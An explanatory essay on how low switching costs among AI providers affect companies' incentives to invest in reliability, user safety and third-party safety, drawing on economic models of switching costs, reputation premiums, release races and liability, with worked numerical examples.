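# Low Switching Costs in AI Products and the Incentive to Invest in Safety

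## Switching costs and the kinds of AI safety

A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time, data or habit by moving to another provider. For many AI products it is small. Someone who pays for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can open an account with Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini and ask the same question there within minutes. A programmer can often switch an application to a rival model by changing a few lines of code. Many customers of AI companies can therefore leave easily, and there are two opposing accounts of how this affects the care these companies take.

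On one account, low switching costs make AI companies rush. If a rival's new model can draw away subscribers in a week, each extra week of testing costs revenue. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, left OpenAI partly because he thought it neglected safety. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic now works under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", which its safety work makes harder to bear. The remark covers commercial pressure of every kind, including the need to turn a profit, so it is weak evidence about switching. Economists have also modeled rushed releases. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), for example, derives premature release from first-mover advantage, the extra market share a firm keeps because it released first.

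The other account is that customers who can leave keep companies careful. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI, 2025), which promotes the movement of personal data between services, argues that the freedom to move aligns market incentives with good outcomes. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models the reverse case, in which customers are trapped. When moving is expensive, a business that monitors its AI vendor and finds a fault can do little about it, and the vendor loses a reason to fix it.

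Both ideas appear in Fortune's profile of Anthropic, which warns that "market gains can quickly disappear" just before a passage headed "Safety leads to sales". The two ideas are compatible, because easy switching could make a company more careful about faults its customers notice and less careful about those they never see.

### The terms

In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) traces switching costs to an investment that a customer makes in one seller and would have to repeat with any other. His examples are moving a bank account, learning a second software package and giving up an airline's frequent-flyer rewards. Similarly, a subscriber who has spent months telling an AI chatbot about her job would have to start over with another.

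*Lock-in* occurs when switching costs keep a customer with a provider they would otherwise leave. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, stress that it hinders buyers from responding to changes in suppliers' efficiency. For example, a company is locked in if it would rather use a rival's model but stays because its customer-service system depends on stored documents that it cannot easily move.

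*Multihoming* means using two or more competing providers at the same time. For example, a programmer might pay for Claude to write code and ask Gemini quick questions. In a survey of 237 unusually tech-savvy users, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 82.4% had used two or more models in the past six months. That figure probably includes some people who switched from one model to another and never used both at the same time.

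*Retention* is the share of customers still paying or active after a stated period. If 1,000 people subscribe to a coding assistant in January and 700 still pay in April, its three-month retention is 70%. That number alone doesn't show whether the 700 are satisfied or find it hard to leave. They may stay because of *differentiation*, the differences between products that make some customers prefer one at equal price. For example, one user may prefer Claude's code and another ChatGPT's tone. In *Up the Stack*, an essay on the business of AI, Narayanan and Kapur argue that the leading models are largely undifferentiated, but that the products built on them are much less interchangeable.

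### Where the costs come from

The most familiar source of switching costs is saved memory, the facts and preferences a chatbot records about its user. *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who use several models, describes a participant who used only Gemini for hobbies because it "knows I'm crazy about birds". Teaching another model the same things seemed like too much work to the participant.

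Businesses also become tied to a model through their prompts, the written instructions that steer it. Developers tune prompts until the answers are right, and a prompt that works on one model may work worse on the next. *Prompt Migration* (2025) examines this problem through the case of Tursio, a search application for companies. The problem arises whenever the underlying model changes, including when the same provider updates it. Staying with a provider therefore also takes work, and only the extra work of moving to another should count as a switching cost.

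Integrations tie the model to a customer's other software. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), each provider's own format for calling outside tools requires adapter work, and provider-hosted memory services and document stores are costly to export. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools, removes part of that work. Even so, this friction can grow while the price of tokens, the small units of text that providers usually bill for, keeps falling.

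A less visible switching cost is the loss of cached context. Providers keep a processed copy of a long conversation for a while and charge much less to read it again. To measure this loss, *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) sent the same history to a DeepSeek model that had it cached and to a Qwen model that did not. The new provider's charge exceeded the old one's cached charge by 1,225% at 10,000 tokens and by 2,529% at 200,000 tokens. These percentages measure the value of the cache, since the new provider was 44% to 47% cheaper than the DeepSeek model's own uncached price. The customer also pays the premium only on the first request, because the new provider then has a cached copy.

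The remaining switching costs come from contracts and habit. Narayanan and Kapur list multi-year agreements, committed spending and prepaid credits, but they doubt that these will hold large buyers for long, because experienced purchasing departments will insist on portability before they sign. They count skill in using one vendor's product and attachment to a model's personality as habit.

### What a switch involves

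Chatbot subscribers can switch mostly by copying and pasting. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* tells users to paste a ready-made prompt into the old chatbot, then paste its answer into Claude's memory settings. The company advertises that this takes under a minute. The new chatbot receives whatever the old one wrote about the user, which may be incomplete. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes the same procedure for memory and another for full conversations, in which the user downloads an archive from ChatGPT or Claude and uploads it to Gemini. This can take up to a day. According to Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, there is little else to relearn.

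Google excludes work and school accounts, as well as everyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, even though European data protection law obliges companies to transfer personal data directly between services on request. Companies have mostly yet to meet this obligation, as DTI notes in *A turning point for AI portability* (2026). Users also cannot easily choose which conversations to take. In *How to Divorce Your Chatbot*, Tech and Social Cohesion (2026) describes a free tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology that flags sensitive conversations before a transfer, but users must install the programming language Python to use it.

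A model router makes it easier for developers to switch between AI models. It is a service that sends software's requests to many competing models through one programming interface (API). Real Python's *OpenRouter* explains how to set up one such router, OpenRouter, which covers more than 400 models from over 70 providers. The developer points existing code at the router's address, supplies its key and pays from one prepaid balance. To switch to another company's model, the developer then mostly just has to change the model name in the request and retest prompts as needed. If a provider goes down, OpenRouter can also move its traffic to a competitor automatically, without anyone deciding to switch.

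Switching is hardest for a company that has built agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, into its workflows. It has to reconnect tools, reset permissions, move stored documents, test each process again and perhaps wait for a contract to expire. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) therefore assumes that such a firm effectively depends on one provider even where several compete, though it grants that routing software reduces this dependence. Narayanan and Kapur expect the dependence to grow. They give the example of Claude Tag, a June 2026 product that works more like a colleague than a tool. Such an agent absorbs the unwritten knowledge of every team it serves and could become, in their words, "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired". This is a forecast, and it would take payment and contract records to show whether lock-in among business customers is actually growing.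 Large savings can still lead a company to switch. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the cheaper DeepSeek, a case that *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites to show that switching costs delay customers' departure but do not prevent it.

### Reliability, user safety and third-party safety

"Safety" covers several things that customers are in very different positions to police.

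| | What it covers | Who bears the harm | Who can see the problem before buying | Who can respond by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Whether the product does its task correctly and stays available | The customer | The customer, in part: a trial exposes frequent errors but seldom rare ones | The customer |
| User safety | Protection of the user from harm such as leaked data, dangerous advice or manipulation | The user | Mostly the developer and specialist testers | The user, after noticing the harm; the employer or parent, where they pay |
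| Third-party safety | Protection of people who are not customers, including from misuse and large-scale catastrophe | People outside the sale | The developer and specialist testers, and sometimes nobody | Only customers who care on other people's behalf |

When a coding assistant breaks a program, that is a reliability failure, and the program's owner will probably notice it the same day. User safety failures can take much longer to notice. A leak of private conversations may be discovered months later, and someone flattered by a chatbot into a bad decision may never blame the chatbot. Economists speak of *hidden quality* when buyers cannot judge a product before buying it, and sometimes not even afterwards. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that AI help with writing or matters of judgement has hidden quality, as do the services of lawyers and consultants. Buyers who cannot compare quality rely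 on reputation and trust, which slows switching even where the technical switching cost is close to zero.

Better information can help with hidden quality, but it does much less for third-party safety. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that three in five of more than 130 models failed a counter-terrorism safety test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. A subscriber who reads that result learns something about the product but has little selfish reason to cancel, because the likely victims are strangers. The risk to them is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. The economist Daniel Spulber defines externalities as interactions that are inefficient because they take place outside the market. For example, a criminal may use an AI model to defraud someone who doesn't subscribe to it and so can't respond by cancelling.

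### The safety that competition leaves out

Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, drew a distinction that cuts across these categories. Replying to a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, he granted that competition will reward safety where it is critical to winning. He proposed using the word "safety" only for those parts of safety that do not contribute to performance and that a company intent on winning would neglect.

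The residual only partly overlaps with third-party safety. A bank worried about its own reputation may refuse to buy a model that criminals misuse, in which case some protection of strangers helps win sales. Part of user safety also falls into the residual, because a chatbot that agrees with everything its users believe may please them while harming them.

Dafoe also defined competitive pressure in a way that can be written in symbols. Let p(x, y) be the probability that a developer wins when it invests x in winning and its rival invests y. The pressure is then ∂p/∂x, the gain in p from slightly more investment while y stays the same. It is near zero if luck decides the outcome or if one side is too far ahead for effort to matter, and it can be high when the two are closely matched. As it rises, companies that stay in the race spend more on winning and less on other things they value. Dafoe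 was not discussing switching costs, but low switching costs plausibly increase this pressure, because a small lead in quality should win more customers when they can move freely. If customers can see and value a safety feature, investing in that feature also improves the developer's chance of winning.

In his account, the squeeze on safety can occur even without harm to outsiders, though such harm makes the outcome worse. A developer may knowingly accept more risk to itself to keep up with rivals, much as bidders in an all-pay auction spend money competing for a prize that only one of them wins, with the losers also paying their bids.

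### The causal chain

The claim that easy switching erodes safety joins four steps, and each can fail separately.

1. Switching is easy. Prices, contracts and the effort of moving bear on this, and the answer may differ between a student with a free account and an insurance company.
2. Customers respond to rivals' releases. People who could leave often don't. Usage data can show whether they move after a launch, and price elasticity, the percentage change in demand for a one percent change in price, measures a related response.
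3. The company fears losing them. Managers may overrate or underrate the danger, and their beliefs drive their decisions more directly than the true numbers do.
4. The company cuts safety work. It might respond by lowering prices, buying more computing power or adding features, and leave its testing alone.

In the hopeful account, customers also respond to failures, but the company fears that response and spends more on prevention. Much therefore depends on what customers react to. To estimate how much people value each feature of a product, researchers can run a choice experiment, in which people choose between product profiles whose features vary at random.

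Companies may also rush for reasons unrelated to losing customers. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which the prize for being first drives companies to hurry, and it could do so even if no customer ever changed provider. A shortened safety test therefore supports the link between low switching costs and weaker safety only if there is also evidence that the company feared losing customers.

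## What economic theory says about switching and product quality

Economists studied switching costs and product quality long before chatbots existed, but mostly separately. Those who study switching costs ask how firms treat customers who find it hard to leave, and usually assume that buyers can judge quality. In work on reputation, economists ask why a firm would supply good quality when buyers cannot judge it beforehand. An analysis of AI safety needs both, because customers can often switch products easily but can rarely check how safe a product is.

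### Bargains first, high prices later

A switching cost gives a seller power over its existing customers, so sellers compete hard to win customers in the first place. In their 2006 survey, Farrell and Klemperer explain this with two identical firms, one customer and two periods. The product costs c₁ to supply in the first period and c₂ in the second, and the customer loses s by switching. In the second period, the rival cannot charge less than c₂ without losing money, so the firm that has the customer can charge just under c₂ + s. Both firms anticipate this extra s and compete for the customer by cutting the first-period price to c₁ − s. If a year's service costs $10 to supply and switching costs $4, the customer pays $6 in the first year and $14 in the second. The $20 total is the same as it would be without switching costs.

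Switching costs are harmless only if firms return all the later profit to buyers as early discounts. Klemperer points out that firms may waste it on marketing instead, and that low early prices followed by high later ones mislead buyers. When printers are cheap and ink is expensive, for example, people may buy too good a printer and then print too little.

The survey's most important point for safety, made in a single sentence, is that firms can exploit locked-in consumers with low quality just as well as with high prices. In the example, the firm could keep charging $10 in the second year and let the product's value to the customer fall by up to $4. A contract that fixes the future price does little to prevent this if it can't also specify future quality. However, the model covers only quality that the customer cares about, so it gives no reason to expect lock-in to make a firm treat people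 who aren't its customers better or worse.

Whether switching costs raise prices on average is less clear than the second-year price suggests. Farrell and Klemperer think they usually do. A firm with many locked-in customers would rather charge them more than compete for new ones (the "fat cat" effect), which lets its rivals compete less hard too. Buyers who expect to be locked in also care less about today's discount. But *Costlier switching strengthens competition even without advertising* (2021) cites models in which a medium switching cost leads to lower prices than none, and only high ones raise them. The effect can also go either way in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?*, a study of telephone numbers that customers can take to a new carrier. Farrell and Klemperer knew of no convincing field evidence on profits, only a supportive laboratory experiment.

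In economic models of switching costs, firms usually earn thinner margins when customers can switch easily. This mostly benefits customers in these models because they know the quality of every product before they buy.

### Why a firm keeps up quality that buyers cannot see

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models a market where no courts enforce promises and no managers value honesty for its own sake. Before buying, customers can tell only whether a product meets some minimum quality. A firm that promises higher quality but delivers the minimum saves money once, then loses all its customers when they learn what it did.

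Even this drastic punishment fails if the price only covers the cost of good quality, because the firm then loses no profit when future sales disappear. Buyers understand this, so they refuse to pay for promised quality and get the minimum. Firms maintain good quality only if the price is far enough above cost that the future profit outweighs the one-off gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" that customers pay for honest service.

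The customers in their model have no switching costs. In each period they pick at random among the firms with clean records. Good quality that customers can't see is therefore possible even when they can switch freely, as long as something keeps the price up.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large the premium must be. The derivation is easy to follow in a working-paper version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980). Let c(q) be the cost of quality q, c(q₀) the cost of the minimum quality, and r the interest rate over one period. A firm that cheats once and quits earns p − c(q₀). A firm that stays honest earns p − c(q) in every period, which is worth (1 + r)/r times as much today. Honesty pays if

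p ≥ c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)].

New firms have to sell at the minimum-quality price until they have built a reputation, so in the long run the premium only repays that early loss. If careful testing adds $2 to the cost of serving a customer and r is 10%, the required premium is just 20 cents.

The premium is this small because buyers discover the true quality after one period. If true quality escapes notice with probability γ, the premium rises to r/(1 − γ) times the cost saved. For a flaw that stays hidden nine times out of ten, it rises from 20 cents to $2. Shapiro gives a safety feature as his example of an attribute that is hard to detect even after purchase. Long delays before discovery also raise the premium. In an earlier article, *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982), he concluded that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards good quality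 with a lag.

A legal minimum standard lowers the premium because a seller then saves less by cheating. If the law required $1.50 of the $2 in testing, buyers who discover cheating after one period would need to pay a premium of only 5 cents. But customers who would have preferred a cheaper, worse product are worse off.

The profit at stake doesn't have to show up in a firm's accounts. Klein and Leffler expect firms to compete it away by spending on things that are worthless outside the firm, such as a logo, an expensive sign or advertising. These serve as collateral, which the firm forfeits if it cheats. Equipment serves this purpose only to the extent that the firm couldn't resell it. By this reasoning, an AI company that loses money every year can still have a lot at stake if its value depends on future profits that a scandal would wipe out. Computer chips that it could rent to someone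 else don't add to that stake.

Economists who study reputation and those who study switching costs both describe firms that lose money on new customers and earn it back later. If customers stay because they trust the firm, a lapse that destroys their trust also eliminates the later profit. If they stay because leaving is difficult, the firm keeps most of that profit, since leaving is as difficult after the lapse as before. A high profit margin therefore doesn't prove that a firm has a strong incentive to be careful, because the incentive depends on why customers are paying that margin.

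### When competition eats the premium

Klein, Leffler and Shapiro assume that buyers distrust any firm that charges less, and this sustains the price premium. In *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, Kranton (2003) asks whether rational buyers would distrust such a firm.

In her model, firms set prices, customers choose a firm and pay, and only then do firms decide on quality. Everyone learns the quality at the end of the period. The price that keeps firms honest is

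p* = c_H + [(1 − δ)/δ] × (σ_max/σ_avg) × (c_H − c_L).

Here c_H and c_L are the costs of high and low quality, and δ is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar received next period. The ratio σ_max/σ_avg compares the largest market share a firm might have with its average share. If shares never vary, the ratio is 1 and the formula reduces to Shapiro's, because (1 − δ)/δ is the interest rate. If shares vary, a firm having an unusually good year has more customers to cheat now than it expects to lose later, so the price must be higher to deter it from cutting quality.

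Kranton's main point is that today's price does not affect a firm's temptation to cheat today. Customers have already paid, so delivering low quality saves the firm c_H − c_L on each of them, whatever the price was. The profit it expects from later sales deters it from cheating. A firm that offers a discount this year and expects to serve more customers at the full price afterwards therefore has an incentive to deliver high quality. Buyers can work this out, so they accept the discount. Every other firm can do the same, so p* cannot last, and without p* no equilibrium with high quality exists.

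This collapse happens only if the discount raises the firm's expected market share enough to pay for itself and does not raise the ratio of largest to average share. Both conditions depend on whether the new customers stay. If they are bargain hunters who will leave next year, the firm does best by cheating them while it can, so rational buyers don't trust the offer.

In Kranton's model, the collapse depends on customers who can be won over by a discount and then stay. Very high switching costs would prevent it because no discount would move anyone. Customers with no attachment to any firm would also prevent it, although their switching can make market shares more volatile and so raise the premium that firms need. A price war over AI subscribers who will form habits therefore fits the model's conditions better than a router that sends each request to whichever AI provider is cheapest at the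 moment.

Kranton's model excludes some things that could preserve the premium. Its firms don't punish one another for price cuts, for example, though a small group of companies might learn to. She concludes that trade associations that restrain competition may protect quality, but grants that high prices have drawbacks of their own. American courts have shown little sympathy for that argument. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's claim that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe construction.

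### Models that join switching costs to quality

Few economists have modeled switching costs and the choice of quality together. *Two at the Top* (Gehrig and Stenbacka, 2005) does so with two firms that first choose quality and then compete on price for two periods. In the second period, each firm can offer the other's customers a special price. In older models without switching costs, one firm picks a lower quality because two identical products would set off a price war. Gehrig and Stenbacka find that if switching costs differ enough between customers, both firms choose the top quality, because switching costs protect some of their profit even when their products are identical.

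A firm with better quality also keeps more of its customers in this model. A third of each firm's customers switch when the two firms are equally good, but if one is better, it loses less than a third and its rival loses more. The model assumes, however, that buyers see quality perfectly and that good quality costs no more to produce than bad. These assumptions remove the temptation to skimp that makes safety a problem, so the result doesn't carry over to expensive safety tests that customers don't see.

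*Customer Capital and Dynamic Barriers to Entry* (2026) models a market in which new customers arrive at a firm at random, learn its quality by using the product, and then either stay or leave at a fixed rate. A firm can pay once for an upgrade that lowers this rate. Because the upgrade costs the same however many customers benefit, firms wait until they have enough customers to justify it. If too many new firms keep entering, firms may never upgrade, and the industry can stay at low quality.

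Safety testing has a similar cost structure, since testing a model for dangerous behaviour costs about the same whether it has a million users or a hundred million. But this mechanism works only if some customers can leave, because the firm profits from the upgrade by keeping customers who would otherwise have left.

*Effects of switching costs on innovative investment*, by Nie, Wang and colleagues, presents a model of innovation in which switching costs can strengthen competition and lead strong firms to charge less. However, the innovation in this model lowers production costs, and a firm may want cheaper production without wanting a safer product.

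### A worked illustration

A small calculation can combine these forces. The numbers are invented for illustration and estimate nothing about any real company.

A firm earns m per customer per year before it spends c on safety. If it skips the spending for a year, a lapse follows, which customers notice with probability d. A share l of them then leaves. Let x be the discount factor multiplied by yearly retention in the absence of a lapse. A careful firm expects m − c from a customer each year. Next year's profit counts for x, the year after for x², and so on, so the customer's future is worth x(m − c)/(1 − x) today. Skipping safety saves c and puts a fraction d·l of that future value at risk. Safety therefore pays if

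c ≤ x·d·l·(m − c)/(1 − x).

Take a safety cost of $2, a one-in-ten chance that customers notice, and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Case | Earnings before safety, m | Share who leave after a noticed lapse, l | Yearly retention without a lapse | Future profit per customer | Expected loss from skipping safety | Does safety pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers free to leave | $10 | 60% | 100% | $72.00 | $4.32 | Yes |
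| Lock-in | $10 | 10% | 100% | $72.00 | $0.72 | No |
| Price competition | $2.40 | 60% | 100% | $3.60 | $0.22 | No |
| Restless customers | $10 | 60% | 45% | $5.45 | $0.33 | No |

In the first case, a lapse puts 6% of $72, or $4.32, at risk, which is more than the $2 it saves. Lock-in removes most of this penalty because only one in ten customers who notice a lapse acts on it. The other two failures occur without lock-in. Customers are as ready to punish a lapse as in the first case, but the firm loses less when they leave, either because competition has cut the profit it earns from each of them or because most would soon have left anyway.

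Easy switching thus raises l, which favours safety, but may lower m and retention, which works against it. Whether the total effect favours safety depends on where a market starts. With 60% leaving after a noticed lapse and full retention, the firm needs to earn about $5.70 per customer before safety spending. If it earns $10 per customer, it needs to keep about 90% of its customers each year. Checking whether AI companies come close to that rate would require payment records.

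Lock-in looks somewhat better for safety if it also lets the firm charge more. If only 10% of customers leave, investing in safety becomes profitable once the margin per customer, m, reaches about $24.20. At that margin, the firm has reason to worry about losing even a few customers. But as the share who leave, l, approaches zero, no realistic margin is high enough to make the investment profitable.

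The cost of testing per customer can also matter. Suppose the $2 is each customer's share of a fixed testing budget, and competition halves the number of customers. The share rises to $4 and the expected loss from skipping the tests falls to $3.24, so a firm that earns $10 per customer stops testing. *Customer Capital and Dynamic Barriers to Entry* describes this trap, which can occur without a price war.

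The calculation's biggest omission by far is the effect of reputation on new customers. Suppose the firm expects to sign up one new customer next year for each current one, and that news of a lapse would put off 60% of them. In the lock-in case, this raises the expected loss by $4.32 to $5.04, and investing in safety is profitable again. People who haven't signed up yet are not locked in, so a growing company may stay careful even if its current customers can't easily leave. Counting new customers only doubles the expected loss in the price-competition case, to $0.43, which is still far too little to make investing in safety profitable.

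This correction works only if buyers learn about past failures. Klein and Leffler note that cheating becomes more profitable when new buyers who haven't heard about those failures keep arriving. They also show that reputation stops working when everyone knows which period will be a firm's last, because the firm then has no future sales to protect. A start-up that is about to run out of money would be in nearly the same position.

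The example also assumes that safety spending prevents every lapse, but real testing misses some problems, and a firm that skips testing may be lucky enough to avoid a lapse. It leaves out lawsuits and regulators, which would add to the cost of a lapse whether or not customers cancel. It also assumes that customers can switch to a better provider. If they believe that every provider skimps on safety in the same way, few will leave, however easy it is. Customers may also stay with a firm that has a long good record because they attribute a failure to bad luck.

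### Harm to people outside the sale

In this calculation, a firm loses business only when customers discover that they got less than they paid for. Harm to third parties doesn't make the product worse for the customer, so for third-party safety d is close to zero, and so is the whole right-hand side. Raising l to 100%, increasing the margin or assuming perfect retention doesn't help, because customers have nothing to react to. In the first case of the table, even if every customer left after a noticed lapse, d would have to be at least 2.8% for safety to be profitable.

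News reports can raise d from outside, but l then depends on customers who act for other people's sake or to protect their own reputation. Low switching costs make it easier for these customers to leave. These models assume buyers who care about their own purchases, so how many customers leave for other reasons is an empirical question.

Most of these models also assume that firms care only about profit. A company whose managers want to protect people who aren't its customers can pay for that out of its profit margin, at least for a while. If easy switching has already reduced that margin, a rival that doesn't spend on this protection can charge less or buy more computing power, and customers who can't tell which firm is more careful will have no reason to prefer the one that is.

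## Models of AI firms that choose between speed and safety

In the calculation above, a firm saves money by neglecting safety. Economists who model AI companies mostly study the incentive to neglect it to save time. A company that skips three months of testing reaches the market three months earlier, and its gain depends on whether the customers it wins in those months stay.

In most formal models of AI competition, companies hurry because the first to arrive keeps the customers or wins a one-off prize. Anything that helps latecomers catch up, including easy switching, should then make companies more patient, which is the opposite of the usual worry about easy switching. But nearly all of these models leave out the customers that companies already have, and this omission matters for the conclusion.

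### Releasing now or testing first

Choi and colleagues model two identical firms that have each just built an AI system. Each can release it now, in period one, or test it first and decide in period two. A firm with a safe system and no rival earns 1 per period, which serves as the unit for everything else. Five quantities drive the result:

- λ is the probability that a system is unsafe.
- L is the firm's liability, the amount it pays if an unsafe system causes a catastrophe.
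- β is the precision of testing, the probability that tests catch an unsafe system. Tests never raise a false alarm.
- ρ is the correlation between the two systems' risks, from 0 to 1. It is high if both firms build on the same methods and so tend to share flaws.
- k is the share of the market, always more than half, that a firm with a safe system keeps in period two if it alone released in period one.

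An unsafe system always causes harm in the period of its release, and the firm then withdraws it. Firms that release at the same time split the market equally.

Early users' data can raise k by improving the AI model, and so can using a good AI model to build the next one. Choi and colleagues also name switching costs as a source of k, since an AI agent that has learned a customer's habits is hard to replace. In their model, lock-in therefore increases the incentive to rush.

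Suppose that λ = 0.2, L = 5 and ρ = 0.5, that testing is perfect (β = 1) and that both periods count equally. A firm that releases in period one has a 0.8 chance of earning 1 and a 0.2 chance of losing 5, for an average loss of 0.2. A monopolist would test first. Two firms that could coordinate would also wait, because they would learn everything from perfect tests that they would from an early release.

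Being first pays off in period two only if both systems are safe, since otherwise there is no rival to keep out. Both are safe with probability (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ) = 0.72, so being first is worth 0.72 × (k − 0.5). If the rival waits, the early firm bears the whole expected loss of 0.2, and releasing early is worthwhile only if k exceeds about 0.78. If the rival also releases early, the two firms share the market and therefore the loss. Each then expects to lose only 0.1, so releasing early is worthwhile once k exceeds about 0.64.

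The table gives one firm's expected profit over both periods at three values of k.

| k | Both wait | Both release early | Releases early, rival waits | Waits, rival releases early | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.37 | Both wait |
| 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.30 | Both wait, or both rush |
| 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.19 | Both rush |

At k = 0.85, each firm does better by releasing early whatever its rival does, so both get 0.34 when they could have had 0.44. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. At k = 0.70, there are two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither firm wants to depart from alone. Each firm will wait if it expects its rival to wait, but will release early for fear of missing out if it expects its rival to do so. In this range, a believable promise to finish testing could be enough to prevent early releases. Above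 0.78 it wouldn't be, because a firm gains by releasing early even when it is sure its rival will wait.

Similar technology makes the problem worse. If the two systems were certain to share any flaw, the upper threshold would fall from 0.78 to 0.75, because a firm with a safe system would then be sure to face a competitor. If the systems' risks were independent, the threshold would rise to 0.81.

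Easier switching should lower k and so make both firms more patient. Choi and colleagues don't analyze that case, but they recommend policies that shrink the first mover's advantage, such as public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Easier switching may also lower prices, and an appendix to their paper allows for this by letting competition reduce the profit on each customer. Every firm then has less reason to release early, because the customers it could win by doing so are worth less. If profits fell by 30% whenever both firms were in the market, both firms in the example would wait unless k exceeded about 0.90. In the reputation models, by contrast, thin margins weakened the incentive to be careful.

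The appendix also shows that thinner margins sometimes widen the range of conditions under which a race to the bottom occurs, which seems to contradict the previous finding. This happens because Choi and colleagues define such a race by the firms' joint profit, and thinner margins reduce the joint benefit of early release faster than they reduce each firm's private benefit. Firms release early less often, but a wider range of early releases lowers their joint profit.

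### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms release later than is best for them. Suppose that the two systems share any flaw (ρ = 1), that tests catch 85% of unsafe systems and that k is only 0.55, with λ and L as before. If one firm releases its system, the other learns at no cost whether its own is safe. The firm that releases first earns 0.24 and the one that waits earns 0.36. If both wait and rely on their tests, each earns 0.26, so neither wants to go first. Together, however, they would earn 0.60 if one went first and only 0.52 if both waited.

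A low k causes this standoff, so easier switching makes it more likely. Whether that is bad depends on who would be harmed by an accident. Choi and colleagues judge "insufficient entry" by the firms' joint profit, but they also show that everyone is better off if neither firm releases early, provided the harm to society is large enough and the two periods count about equally. In that case, a firm that free-rides on its rival's experiment is delaying a release that should be delayed anyway.

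Poor tests can lead a firm to release early even without competition. With the same λ and L, a monopolist would release at once unless its tests detected at least 80% of unsafe systems, because public release is a better test than any it could run in private. This reasoning depends on being able to withdraw a dangerous system after one period of harm, so it doesn't apply to an AI system that nobody can recall, such as one whose weights are on thousands of private computers.

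The model has other limits. Firms choose when to release but not how much to spend on safety, and customers never leave a firm because of an accident. No firm has customers at the start, so a firm that delays its release can't lose existing subscribers.

### Businesses that build on someone else's model

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models safety spending in a market where competing businesses rent a language model from one provider. In Tsoy's example, the businesses are travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, while the provider suffers no direct loss. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the rental fee. Each agency can add its own safety training before competing for travellers.

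The agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. It counts that business as a gain, but for the industry as a whole the gain cancels out. Accident costs affect an agency's own profit more than they affect the industry's profit, by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how interchangeable their services are. With three agencies and γ = 0.8, the factor is 2.3. If accidents fall with the square root of the amount of safety data, each agency then trains on about 1.8 times as much safety data as a cartel of the same agencies would choose.

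This result compares competing agencies with a cartel, so it does not prove that more competition brings more safety. When more agencies enter, each earns less and would pay for less safety by itself. But entry also gives the provider a reason to do more training, because training that it does once benefits every agency it serves.

Even so, the provider may do too little safety training, because its fees capture only part of the value. Suppose that it charges flat subscriptions and captures half of the gains, and that the benefit of its data to the agencies is proportional to the square root of the amount of data. It then does a quarter of the safety training that would maximise industry profit. As long as the agencies do some training themselves, they make up the difference, so their chatbots end up just as safe, but at a higher cost.

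In Tsoy's appendix model of markets with several providers, the ease of switching affects the fee an agency pays but not its provider's investment in safety. An agency can force its current provider to lower the fee by threatening to move to another provider. Safety investment stays the same because the threat reduces the total the provider can charge, but not how much more it can charge for a safer model.

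That conclusion holds only if some friction in switching remains. Without any, providers would undercut one another until none earned anything from its customers, and they would leave the market. Safety investment would therefore hold steady as switching became easier, until providers could no longer recover its cost. A real company in that position, however, might cut its safety team long before it closed.

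The other qualification is that the simplest version Tsoy suggests assigns agencies to providers at random, before any provider has chosen its safety investment. A provider therefore can't attract customers by being safer. This removes the main way in which customers who are free to choose might reward safety, so the appendix can't show that they don't reward it in practice. The appendix also only sketches an extension of the main model, with less formal analysis than the results for a single provider.

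Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only everyday failures such as toxic replies and unqualified advice. Under the investment formula, if a failure harmed outsiders but cost the agencies nothing, the agencies would invest nothing in safety and the provider would add nothing to the model's baseline safety, however many agencies competed.

### Liability as a remedy

Liability can turn harm to outsiders into a cost for the firm. In Choi and colleagues' model, the right amount is

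L = D / (1 + C),

where D is the total harm of a catastrophe and C is the benefit that a safe system gives consumers, on top of the firm's profit of 1. If consumers gain 2 and a catastrophe would cost society 15, the firm should pay 5. Charging it for the full harm would make it too cautious, because it receives only a third of the benefit and would be paying for all of the damage.

This rule gives the right incentive to a monopolist or to two firms that act together, but it doesn't stop competing firms from racing. The example above already has L = 5, and both firms still rush when k is 0.85. By the same formulas, liability would have to exceed about 6.5 to rule this out. The extra liability would be harmless if tests were perfect, since a firm that tests first would never have to pay it, but with imperfect tests it would also keep some worthwhile systems off the market. Choi and colleagues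 therefore suggest also reducing the first mover's advantage, or regulating releases directly.

The effect of a law also depends on whether it creates new liability or only moves it around. Tsoy finds that shifting existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on. New liability encourages safety training by making accidents more expensive, but discourages it by making the whole business less profitable. The first effect is stronger if training can prevent most of those accidents.

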